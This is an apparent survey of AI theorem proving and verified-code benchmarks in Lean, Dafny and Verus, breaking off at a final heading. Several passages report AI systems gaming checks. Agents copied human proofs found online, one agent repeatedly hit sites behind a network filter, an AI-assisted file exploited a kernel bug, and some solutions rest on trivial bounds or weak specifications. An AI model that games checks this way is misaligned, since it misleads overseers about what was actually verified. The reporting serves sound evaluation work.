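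This account is the only evidence of who did what, and it came from an employee of Claude's developer in the week the company's shares began trading. The joint statement and the press coverage do not report the model's size, its scaffold, the amount of computation it used, or how many other open problems Claude attempted without success. The proof can be checked without this information, but nobody can tell from the proof alone how much computation such a result takes or how often to expect one.

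### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a guide to claims of this kind, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether the proof is valid rather than exploiting a flaw in Lean. The certificate, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), appeared on 21 November and reports that the proof passes on all four. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the non-profit organization that develops Lean, endorsed the certificate.

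The first question was unusually easy here because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement. Even a short statement can be wrong, as Buzzard shows with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes the theorem in Lean as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ* for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and every *n* ≥ 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the claim is false when *a* = *b* = *c* = 0.

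Other theorems take far more reading to check. Axiom Math, a company that builds AI provers, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Compiling the proof depended more on hardware than on judgement. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 175,187 files without errors, and all obtained the same export file, which contains the finished proof in Lean's core language. Lean source code can run programs as it compiles, but a checker reads the export file as data without executing it.

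### Matching the theorem

A library of 17 million lines could contain a theorem named after the Riemann hypothesis that proves something weaker. The community therefore wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and isolates the statement. In essence it contains:

```
import Mathlib

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

Comparator, a tool from the Lean FRO, then compares this file with the submitted proof. According to its documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Comparator builds and exports both files in a sandbox that restricts what their code can do. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files, so a submission can't redefine the zeta function. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and finally replays the proof through Lean's kernel.

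A second program, con-leche, independently made the same comparison and got the same result. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also tested whether he could use it to prove other statements equivalent to the hypothesis. This helps check the definitions, because a zeta function with a subtle mistake would probably not connect to the rest of number theory as it should.

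### When two kernels make the same mistake

The fourth question had become more pressing in July, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Kumar had produced the file with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which any statement follows. The Lean developers pushed a fix within an hour of his report, according to the account skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

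The usual defence against such bugs is a second kernel written by another programmer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the standard argument that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. But Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted the false Collatz proof. Agreement between separately written kernels is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because they can share a mistake.

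Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead users. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, present in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus short proof appear with Lean's blue checkmarks. A proof that appears to pass in an editor is therefore not enough to establish that the theorem has been proved.

Alpöge's proof went through a more varied set of checks than the Collatz file:

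| Checker | What sets it apart | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official version, in C++ | Accepted |
| nanoda | Independent version in Rust | Accepted in 27 min 42 s |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, with proofs of correctness for some parts | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| con-leche | Has its own correctness proof | Accepted in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Has its own correctness proof | Accepted |

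Five files at first hit lean4lean's limit on computation steps and passed when Sutherland raised it.

### A checker with its own proof

According to the certificate, con-leche and con-ron each have a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they never accept an invalid argument. These proofs address both ordinary programming errors, like the July bug, and the possibility that Lean's logic itself contains a contradiction. If it did, every correctly written kernel would accept a proof of `False`, so adding more kernels wouldn't help.

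The usual way to rule out a contradiction is to translate the logic into set theory. Each proposition becomes a set that has one element if the proposition is true and none if it is false, and each proof becomes an element of the corresponding set. The next step is to show that every rule of the logic respects this translation. `False` becomes the empty set, which has no elements, so `False` has no proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that relates a logic close to Lean's to set theory in this way. The translation needs extra assumptions about very large infinite sets, so "relative to set theory" means that Lean's logic is free of contradictions if set theory with those assumptions is.

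A correctness proof for a checker goes further and shows that the program applies the rules as intended. That guarantee still depends on things such as the hardware, the compiler used to build the checker, and the program that checked the correctness proof, but these are much smaller risks than a mistake somewhere in 17 million lines of AI-written mathematics. A checker with such a proof needn't be slow, since con-leche finished about eight times as fast as nanoda, though the two may not have run under the same conditions.

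### What mathematicians still don't have

The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's checks covered five main theorems, including the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) notes that the proof doesn't settle broader versions for other L-functions.

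No human yet fully understands the proof, according to the Oxford mathematician James Maynard, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had posted a draft explanation by 22 November, but as of December no journal had published a complete account. Early readers think a core idea is to adapt methods from the Weil conjectures, a related set of theorems about equations over finite number systems.

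The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Verification in Lean meets none of these conditions. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

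The best-documented case of AI formalization on this scale is Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September. The mathematics was already known, so the run tested whether a general model could translate and complete a very long argument. For comparison, Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long.

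The 11-day figure is correct for the successful run but doesn't cover the whole effort. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline from 7 to 17 August, followed by two days of rechecking. Anthropic had made earlier attempts, which failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Code from those attempts makes up about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

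The run succeeded after the team moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies. Dozens of agents used the graph to decide what to prove next. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, which caught several false ones early. People wrote no mathematics or Lean apart from the one-line goal, though they sometimes set priorities, such as by asking for Mazur's theorem to be finished soon. The model was general-purpose, roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, and produced about six billion tokens.

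Claude's proof builds on Mathlib and adapts 106 files from two human projects, including Buzzard's. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran Comparator on it, and Xena reports that the proof passed. He needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic lent him, and compiling took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

He thinks the result adds essentially nothing to the mathematics, since the proof follows the published literature, but adds a great deal to what we know about autoformalization. Anthropic says the code isn't yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. That matters to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who support large-scale formalization in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but warn that a rushed effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely waste resources.

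### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Buzzard says about 45% of them come with some Lean code, but he also gives a count of 290, which would be 40%. For about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had checked the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper and its code side by side might assume it had.

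Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, the kind of mistake Lean's kernel catches. Buzzard stresses that nobody has yet worked through all four questions for many of the other papers, though he has no particular reason to expect failures. The release is therefore good evidence that general models now produce large amounts of research-level Lean, but much weaker evidence about how many of the headline results are proved.

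### Leaderboards for harder problems

Lean's website also has a public leaderboard, lean-eval, for hard formalization problems. On 23 November, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first with 264 problems solved. Its solutions include proofs of the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, about how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and of the existence of Milnor's exotic spheres. Participants submit their own solutions and the ranking counts only problems solved, so it gives little information about cost or how systems would compare on equal budgets.

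Some lean-eval problems require the solver to supply definitions as well as proofs. In one, the solver must define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object built from the curve that has a group structure. The solver must then prove its universal property, which says that certain maps out of the curve factor through the Jacobian in exactly one way. Any two objects with that property are essentially the same, so a wrong definition can't pass. Lean can't otherwise check that a definition is the intended one, but this method works only when somebody can state a property that uniquely identifies the object.

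SqueezeBench, where systems must improve proved bounds on unknown quantities, shows a different gap in automatic checking. Manrique and colleagues check submissions using Comparator with both Lean's kernel and nanoda. Comparator would still accept a "bound" defined as an exhaustive search for the exact answer, because such a bound is correct, but nobody could improve it and mathematicians would learn nothing from it. The benchmark therefore also requires each bound to be computable at every *n* up to 100 within a fixed budget, and a person checks for searches hidden above that range.

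Most of the agents' successes there were real arguments. Claude Opus 5 had 82 submissions accepted in 18.9 hours of running time. On the Ruzsa–Szemerédi problem, which concerns how many triples one can choose from *n* points under certain restrictions, it cut the upper bound from the number of all triples to *n*(*n* + 3)/18, rounded down. For 100 points, the bound fell from 161,700 to 572. The two newer Claude models added 60 submissions, and the number of bounds matching the leading term of the best published result rose from four to ten. The benchmark has so far measured formalization more than discovery, because the agents could search the web and one adapted a Lean proof it found there.

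### Could a small prover have written any of it?

Nobody appears to have tried the Riemann hypothesis with a small prover, and there is little reason to think one could find the argument. It is less clear whether one could have done part of the writing. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas in roughly 10.5 million lines, excluding boilerplate, or about 19 lines each on average. Claude used six billion tokens, or around 11,000 per theorem or lemma, well below the 30,000 that Goedel-Prover-V2 could use on a single attempt.

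Averages don't show how difficult the hardest cases are, and short proofs can still be difficult. Specialized provers did badly on TaoBench exercises with many unfamiliar definitions, and the Fermat proof introduces whole theories that Mathlib lacks. Deciding which lemmas to state was also much of the work. The Fermat code is public, so researchers could remove the proofs from a random sample of its lemmas and measure how many a small prover can restore. This would test Hilbert's division of labour, in which a strong model states the lemmas and a small one proves them, on research mathematics instead of competition problems.

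## VeriSoftBench: proof obligations from real software

The test proposed for the Fermat code, removing proofs and measuring how many a model can restore, already exists for software. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 500 theorems, with their proofs removed, from 23 open-source Lean projects that verify compilers, type systems, cryptographic protocols and similar software. Goedel-Prover-V2's 32-billion-parameter model restored about 5% of the proofs and the best general model about 40%, though the two weren't tested under equal conditions. General models released since then have solved nearly all of a 100-task subset. Small models have done well mainly on seL4, an operating-system kernel, after training on that kernel's proofs.

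### Why software proofs depend on their project

Mathlib already defines the concepts used in competition problems, such as integers and continuous functions, and has many theorems about them. A project that verifies a compiler has to define its own programming language, specify what each command does, and state the invariants, which are properties that must stay true while a program runs. No shared library has theorems about these definitions, so the project has to prove its own, usually across many files.

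Xin and colleagues counted everything that each theorem depends on, directly or through other definitions and lemmas. The average theorem in VeriSoftBench depends on about 38 items from other files in its project and 11 from libraries. For PutnamBench, the averages are zero and about three.

### Two definitions of running a program

One task comes from a course on verifying compilers. The project defines a small programming language and describes in two ways what it means to run a program. The theorem, shown here with its variables renamed, connects the two:

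```
theorem cexec_to_reds (before after : store) (prog : com) :
    cexec before prog after →
      star red (prog, before) (.SKIP, after)
```

A `store` records the value of every variable, and a `com` is a program. `cexec before prog after` means that running `prog` from the values in `before` finishes with the values in `after`. `red` describes a single step of a run, giving the remaining program and the resulting store, and `star red` means any number of such steps. `.SKIP` is the program that does nothing, so a run that reaches it has finished. The theorem is that if `cexec` gives a final store, `star red` reaches `.SKIP` with the same store.

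Take the program `x := 1; y := x + 1`. The first definition goes straight from the starting store to one where *x* is 1 and *y* is 2. The second gets there in three steps:

```
x := 1; y := x + 1     (starting store)
SKIP; y := x + 1       (x = 1)
y := x + 1             (x = 1)
SKIP                   (x = 1, y = 2)
```

The general proof uses induction on how `cexec` reached its result, with a case for each kind of command. An assignment takes one step. For two programs in sequence, the induction supplies a chain of steps for each, and the proof has to join the chains. But the first chain describes the first program running alone, so the prover needs a lemma that the same steps work when another program follows. Induction on the size of the program would not work for loops, because after one pass through a loop, the program left to run is the same loop.

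This is a standard exercise in the theory of programming languages. It is hard for a prover because `store`, `com`, `cexec`, `red` and `star` all belong to the project, so nothing the prover has learned about Mathlib applies directly. The best model in the first tests solved only 5 of the 19 tasks from this course, even with the relevant definitions in its prompt.

### The first results

Xin and colleagues excluded theorems that Lean's standard automation could prove. They tested each model under two conditions. In the first, the model received only the definitions and lemma statements it needed, which the researchers identified from the human proof. In the second, it received the whole repository with the proofs removed. Every model made eight attempts at each task.

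| Model | Rounds of repair per attempt | Needed context only | Full repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Up to 3 | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Up to 3 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | Up to 3 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | None | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The first condition is easier than real work, because someone proving a new theorem doesn't know in advance which lemmas the proof will use. Gemini still failed on 59% of the tasks, so finding the right lemmas is only part of the problem.

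The second condition is more realistic but still gives the model some help, because when a repository was too big for the context window, the researchers put the needed material in first and filled the remaining space with other parts of the project. This mattered most for the two largest repositories, which supply 119 of the 500 tasks. Gemini solved 17.6% of those tasks when given the needed context and 10.9% when given the full repository. On the other 381 tasks, it solved 47.6% and 43.7%, respectively.

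### Long chains and invented names

Definitions in these projects build on other definitions. Xin and colleagues measured the longest such chain behind each theorem, and for about half the theorems it had at least five links. Given only the needed context, Gemini solved 38.0% of tasks with chains of one to three links, 25.5% with four to six, and 21.1% with seven or more. All three rates are below Gemini's overall 41.0%, so they can't cover every task, and the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. The trend also holds within individual repositories. Chain length predicted failure better than the length of the human proof did, and much better than the number of definitions a theorem uses directly.

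The most common first error was a name that Lean didn't recognize, which occurred in about half the theorems that Gemini couldn't prove. This happened just as often when the prompt contained only the needed context, so Gemini was inventing names even when the prompt supplied the right ones. Mismatched types came second, at 15% of failures with that prompt.

### Eight proofs against thirty-two

A general model had eight attempts per task, each with up to three rounds of repair, so it could submit up to 32 proofs, 24 of them after seeing Lean's error messages. Goedel-Prover-V2 could submit eight. Xin and colleagues say they gave Goedel no repair rounds because it has its own internal feedback loop. But Goedel can correct a proof only if somebody runs Lean and passes the errors back, and the benchmark's project page, by the Utopia Group, says Goedel was run without repair attempts using Lean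 feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't test Goedel's ability to repair proofs, one of its main skills, and neither did SorryDB's.

Feedback would probably have narrowed the gap without closing it. When Li and colleagues trained this Goedel model to repair its proofs, its PutnamBench total rose from 41 to 110. The same proportional gain would raise its VeriSoftBench score to about 15%, ahead of GPT-5.2 but far behind Gemini. No one has tried this, so the estimate is rough. The general models also differ more from one another than GPT-5.2 does from Goedel, so the results don't separate general models and specialists into two distinct groups.

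Xin and colleagues left four tasks out of both of Goedel's scores because the tasks were too long for its context window. But according to the Utopia Group's page, the full-repository score covers only 44 tasks. The published 5.2% matches 26 of 496 tasks but no whole number out of 44, so the page is probably out of date.

Aristotle, Harmonic's specialized system, did much better than Goedel. It needs a compiled project and a particular version of Mathlib, so Xin and colleagues prepared a separate set of 100 compatible tasks. Aristotle solved 69 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 65. Both could see the statements of earlier lemmas in the same file, including any that the human proof used. Without those, Gemini solved 41. So specialization alone doesn't explain Goedel's low score. But Aristotle isn't known to be small, so its score doesn't support the case for small provers.

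The smallest model in these tests had 32 billion parameters, so they provide no direct evidence about small provers. There also appears to be no public run of Leanstral 1.5 on VeriSoftBench.

### The subset in 2026

Scores on the 100-task subset rose quickly. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* reports 94 solved tasks for the company's own system. According to an earlier company page, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*, the company built it for verifying code. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, then showed that general coding agents could match or exceed that score without special tools:

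| Model | Coding agent | Effort setting | Solved, of 100 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | Extra high | 100 | $135 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | Low | 99 | $101 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | Low | 96 | $157 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | Low | 93 | $69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenCode | Low | 67 | $45 |

The last two rows use the same model at the same setting, so the 26-task difference comes from the coding agent alone. Lwin's scaffold raised the Codex result to 100 and cut the cost to $62.

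The subset is easier than the full benchmark. Nearly half its tasks come from one project, which verifies circuits for zero-knowledge proofs, and only five come from the two largest repositories. Lwin didn't test the other 400 tasks. He ran each configuration once, and his scaffold isn't public.

The human proofs are on the internet, and in early runs some agents found them. Lwin noticed because the agents' proofs were almost identical to the originals. He then restricted the agents' access to files and the network. In a later run, Numina-Lean-Agent made 425 requests to public code-hosting sites while working on 26 of the 86 tasks whose records Lwin audited. The network filter blocked every request.

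Some of the solved tasks also rest on unproved assumptions. Twelve tasks can depend on lemmas elsewhere in the project that use non-standard axioms, and in six of them the axiom is the one behind `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A model can therefore complete its own proof correctly while the software remains unverified. The human proofs have the same dependencies, although Xin and colleagues meant to exclude such theorems. Counting only proofs that rest on Lean's standard axioms lowers Lwin's scores for the unaided agents in Claude Code and Codex to between 82 and 89.

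Larger tasks are still difficult. *Vero* (2026) requires agents to prove many statements about a whole repository. Even when they only had to write proofs, not code, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 proved none of the 82 statements in a repository about constructing the real numbers. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* that a system called CoCo-Prover solved 60.5% of Vero's proof-only tasks.

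Yao and colleagues explain that software proofs differ from mathematical ones because most obligations in a program are routine, while a few need a discovery, such as the right invariant for a loop. CoCo-Prover handles the most routine goals with automation that uses no language model, and decides how much reasoning to use for the rest. A small prover might handle the goals that are too hard for this automation yet need no discovery, but Yao and colleagues tested only frontier models.

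### Statements generated from C code

Engineers often don't write the theorems themselves. They annotate a program with what it should do, and a tool produces verification conditions, statements that together imply the program is correct. One condition might be that an index never runs past the end of an array. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) collected 600 of these conditions from sources that include the Linux kernel's scheduler and translated them into Lean and two older proof assistants, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq). They made the statements harder to prove by deleting hints that developers had added to help automated tools.

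Specialized and general models both solved almost none of the problems. The best specialized prover solved 2.08% in one attempt, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a general model from 2025, solved 1.19%. Conventional automated provers, which use no language model, solved 22%, a rate Xu and colleagues had aimed for when they chose the problems. Both models are so far behind these tools that the specialized prover's lead of less than one point matters little.

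There is less evidence on small provers for other software in Rocq. *RAIN* (2026), for example, lets a language model explore a whole Rocq repository and repair its own proofs, much as general coding agents do in Lean.

### Small models that learned from seL4

The strongest results for small models come from the seL4 microkernel. Its developers spent about 20 person-years proving in Isabelle that roughly 10,000 lines of C meet their specification. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) split 26,081 theorems from those proofs into 181,887 single steps. They used these steps to train two general models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, to predict the next step from the current proof state.

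During a search, the model generates 128 steps for each state it explores. Isabelle tries them, and the program repairs some failed steps, for instance by replacing an invented lemma name with the most similar real one. Other tools discard duplicate states and states with a counterexample. For one theorem about signed overflow, the model generated 8,445 steps, and this filtering left about a quarter of them. If the search fails, a tool called Sledgehammer passes the most promising unfinished goals to conventional automated provers.

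Sledgehammer by itself proved 40.3% of the test theorems. The full system proved 70.4% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 77.6% with the 7-billion-parameter one. (The paper's count of failures implies about 76% for the latter.)

He and colleagues also compared their small trained model with DeepSeek v3.2, a much larger general model, on 200 theorems. DeepSeek proved 5.5% by itself and 52.0% with a tree search, examples of similar proofs and Sledgehammer. The small model proved 70.0% in its own search. This is a clear win for a small model on real software, but DeepSeek could only suggest steps. Unlike the agents in Lwin's tests, it couldn't read through the project, run tools as needed or rewrite its proof. He and colleagues leave a comparison with such agents to future work.

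Training on the project mattered far more than model size. The two small models proved essentially nothing before training, even with the search, but afterward the larger one proved 59.8% and the smaller 57.1% without Sledgehammer. The training also helped on parts of seL4 excluded from it, where the full system with the 7-billion-parameter model proved 69.8%.

Long proofs remained a weakness, as they were for small provers on competition problems. The system proved only about 20% of theorems whose human proofs exceeded ten lines. The theorems it proved account for 36.2% of the human-written proof lines, less than half its headline score. Invented names caused most of its errors too, about 61% of those in its failed searches on one of the test sets.

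In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained another 7-billion-parameter model on seL4, this time to write whole proofs with an explanation of each step. It proved 37.12% of 660 theorems with up to five attempts and 51.67% with up to 256. Like the models in VeriSoftBench's easier condition, it received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used. On 105 of the theorems, the untrained model solved 1. Adding the needed context raised this to 6, training alone raised it to 24, and both together raised it to 57. The context therefore helped little until the model was trained on seL4's proofs.

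The same model proved 53.88% of 451 theorems from three Isabelle projects related to cryptography, so it can prove theorems outside seL4. Zhang and colleagues did not test a frontier model on these theorems, and they again supplied the lemmas from the human proofs. A team starting a new verification project would have neither those lemmas nor thousands of finished proofs for training a small model.

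## Verina, Dafny and Verus: writing specifications and verified code

The models trained on seL4 worked from specifications that people had already written. In a new project, somebody has to write the specification, write code that meets it, and prove that it does. Training for this work has brought mid-sized models close to frontier models at writing short programs together with their proofs. They are further behind at writing proofs for someone else's code, and there is hardly any evidence about how well they write specifications.

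### A valid proof of a weak specification

Suppose someone wants a function that sorts a list, but specifies only that the output must be in order. This Lean function meets that specification:

```
def badSort (l : List Int) : List Int := []

theorem badSort_sorted (l : List Int) :
    (badSort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [badSort]
```

`badSort` returns the empty list for every input. The theorem states that no element of the output is larger than a later one. This is true because the output has no elements, so the proof is valid even though the function is useless for sorting.

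The specification should also require the output to be a permutation of the input, so that each value appears equally often in both. In Lean, this is `(sort l).Perm l`. Requiring only that the output contain the same values as the input would rule out `badSort` but still allow a function that drops duplicates, turning [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2].

A specification can also be too strong. If it required each element to be strictly smaller than the next, no function could satisfy it on the input [2, 2]. A failed proof usually exposes that mistake, whereas a weak specification makes the proof easier.

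### How Verina and CLEVER check specifications

Verina is a set of 189 introductory programming tasks in Lean. Each task has a precondition, which states what the input must satisfy, and a postcondition, which states how the output must relate to the input. According to *VERINA* (2025), people verified the samples, and a tester can score code, specification and proof separately or in combination. Test cases check the code, and Lean checks the proof.

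Specifications are harder to score, because two people can word the same requirement differently. If *R* is the reference postcondition and *S* is the model's, they mean the same thing when

$$\forall x, y:\quad S(x,y) \Leftrightarrow R(x,y)$$

for every input *x* and output *y*. In the sorting example, *R* is "a sorted permutation" and *S* is "sorted". *R* implies *S*, but the input [2, 1] with the output [] satisfies *S* and not *R*, so *S* is too weak. Verina combines formal proof with testing on examples like this one. One wrong output that the specification accepts shows that it is too weak, and one right output that it rejects shows that it is too strong. Passing all the tests doesn't prove that the two are equivalent.

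The CLEVER benchmark takes 161 problems from HumanEval, a standard set of short Python exercises. For each problem, the model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hand-written one, then write a program and prove it correct. The hand-written specifications are designed not to reveal code that a model could copy. When *CLEVER* (2025) introduced the benchmark, no model completed all these steps for more than one problem.

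A low score for specifications on such a test is hard to interpret, though, because a model could write a correct specification and still fail if it can't prove the equivalence. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) points out that failing to find an equivalence proof doesn't show that two specifications differ. In one of its Verina examples, about integer square roots, the two specifications were only moderately similar in form but were equivalent.

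The reference specification can also be wrong, in which case any specification equivalent to it is wrong too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, made its own corrections to CLEVER. It also notes that later work on CLEVER covered only parts of the process, so there is no recent series of scores showing how specification writing improves with model size.

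### An 8-billion-parameter model for proofs about code

There is much more evidence on proofs. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, starting from Qwen3-8B, to prove Lean programs correct. It learned from 281,000 examples of splitting a theorem into lemmas and 151,000 of proving the lemmas, written by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for good splits. A split earned a reward only if Lean confirmed that the lemmas imply the theorem and random testing found no counterexample to any lemma. The reward was larger when the lemmas had fewer logical and program operators relative to the theorem. In one example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8, so the reward is at most 1 − 8/18, or about 0.56. A lemma that merely restates the theorem earns nothing, which addresses the failure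 that LEAP needed a separate reviewer to prevent.

The finished model proved 68.8% of Verina's theorems, 54.0% of CLEVER's and 62.3% of those in AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms. In these tests the model wrote only the proofs. Verina includes the programs, and for the other two sets GPT-5.2 wrote the programs and people checked them.

Across all three sets, the 8B model proved 62.0%. The best of the other models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Pro and specialized provers of up to 671 billion parameters, proved about 24%. But the general models had 128 attempts at each proof and had to write each attempt in a single pass, while the 8B model could split theorems and revise its proofs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the amount of computation across models.

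A frontier model with a good scaffold does better. Ganguly and colleagues report that EasyProver, running Claude Fable 5, resolved all 189 Verina tasks. "Resolved" includes disproofs, so some of the theorems the 8B model faced may have been unprovable. EasyProver also resolved 597 of the 600 verification conditions that earlier language models had almost all failed to prove.

### Letting a solver do the routine work

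In Lean, the prover has to supply every step that its tactics can't find. Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, leaves more of the work to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. This Dafny method returns the first position of a target number in a list, or the list's length, written `|items|`, if the target is absent:

```
method FirstPosition(items: seq<int>, target: int)
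  returns (pos: nat)
  ensures pos <= |items|
  ensures pos < |items| ==> items[pos] == target
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> items[j] != target
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < |items| && items[pos] != target
    invariant pos <= |items|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> items[j] != target
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` lines are the specification, and the `invariant` lines are annotations that serve only to help the proof. Dafny translates the whole method into logical formulas and passes them to the Z3 solver.

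The solver can't run the loop for every possible list, so it relies on the invariants. It checks that they hold before the loop starts, which is trivial here because no position comes before 0, and that each pass preserves them. The loop continues only if the number at `pos` isn't the target, so "the target doesn't appear before `pos`" is still true after `pos` increases by one. When the loop ends, the second invariant gives the last line of the specification. If the programmer deletes that invariant, the proof fails even though the code is still correct.

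This division of labour could favour small models, which do worst on long proofs, because a few correct hints may be enough where Lean would need dozens of steps. However, Dafny produces no finished proof for a small kernel to check, so users have to trust Dafny and its solver. *MINIF2F-DAFNY* (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2025) adds that Dafny explains little when a proof fails and that reordering the hints can break a proof.

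### Does the solver help weaker models more?

Bakšys and colleagues tested this division of labour by translating miniF2F into Dafny. Without hints, the solver proved 95 of the 244 test problems (38.9%). Lean's most powerful automatic tactic of this kind, `grind`, proved 79 by itself. One of the problems the Dafny solver proved was the first problem of the first International Mathematical Olympiad, which is to show that 21*n* + 4 and 14*n* + 3 have no common factor greater than 1. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of it is about 20 lines long.

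Eight general models then supplied hints, with four attempts per problem and up to three corrections per attempt. The last column below is calculated from their scores.

| Model | Solved | Problems beyond the solver's 95 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 43.4% | 11 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 30B | 44.7% | 14 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 45.5% | 16 |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 48.8% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.7% | 58 |

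The 20-billion-parameter model's score is more than two thirds of Opus 4.6's, but nearly all of it comes from the solver. Among the problems that needed hints, Opus solved about five times as many. The solver therefore raises the weaker models' scores without making them much better at the problems that need hints.

A hint that works can be very short. One problem is to show that *pq* − (*p* + *q*) can't equal 194 for primes *p* and *q* between 4 and 18. If it did, (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) would be 195. The hint generated by Qwen 3 Coder 30B was that 195 is odd and that the possible values of *p* − 1, which are 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16, are all even. The solver completed the proof from that hint.

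None of these models had special training in Dafny, and the Qwen and GPT-OSS models often confused its syntax with Lean's. Training may matter more than the choice of language. In Lean, Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter model solves well over 80% of the same problems, though with more attempts.

A larger comparison comes from the vericoding benchmark, which has 12,504 tasks in Lean, Dafny and Verus. The model receives a specification and writes both the code and the proof. Tan reports these results for the general models of 2025:

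| Language | Tasks tested | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,161 | Claude Opus 4.1, 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5, 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | GPT-5, 17.9% | 26.8% |

The three sets of tasks differ somewhat, but the gap also appears on a group of 172 tasks from one source, where the best model solved 90.7% in Dafny and 34.9% in Lean. Verus also relies on a solver, yet its scores are far below Dafny's, so the solver can't fully explain the gap. Another likely cause is a shortage of examples. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) counts only eight open-source systems verified in Verus, totaling under 200,000 lines of code.

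The comparison doesn't include small open models. One hint in their favour is that GPT-5-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-5, had the best score of any single model on a group of 677 Dafny tasks, though OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

### Training that rewards weak specifications

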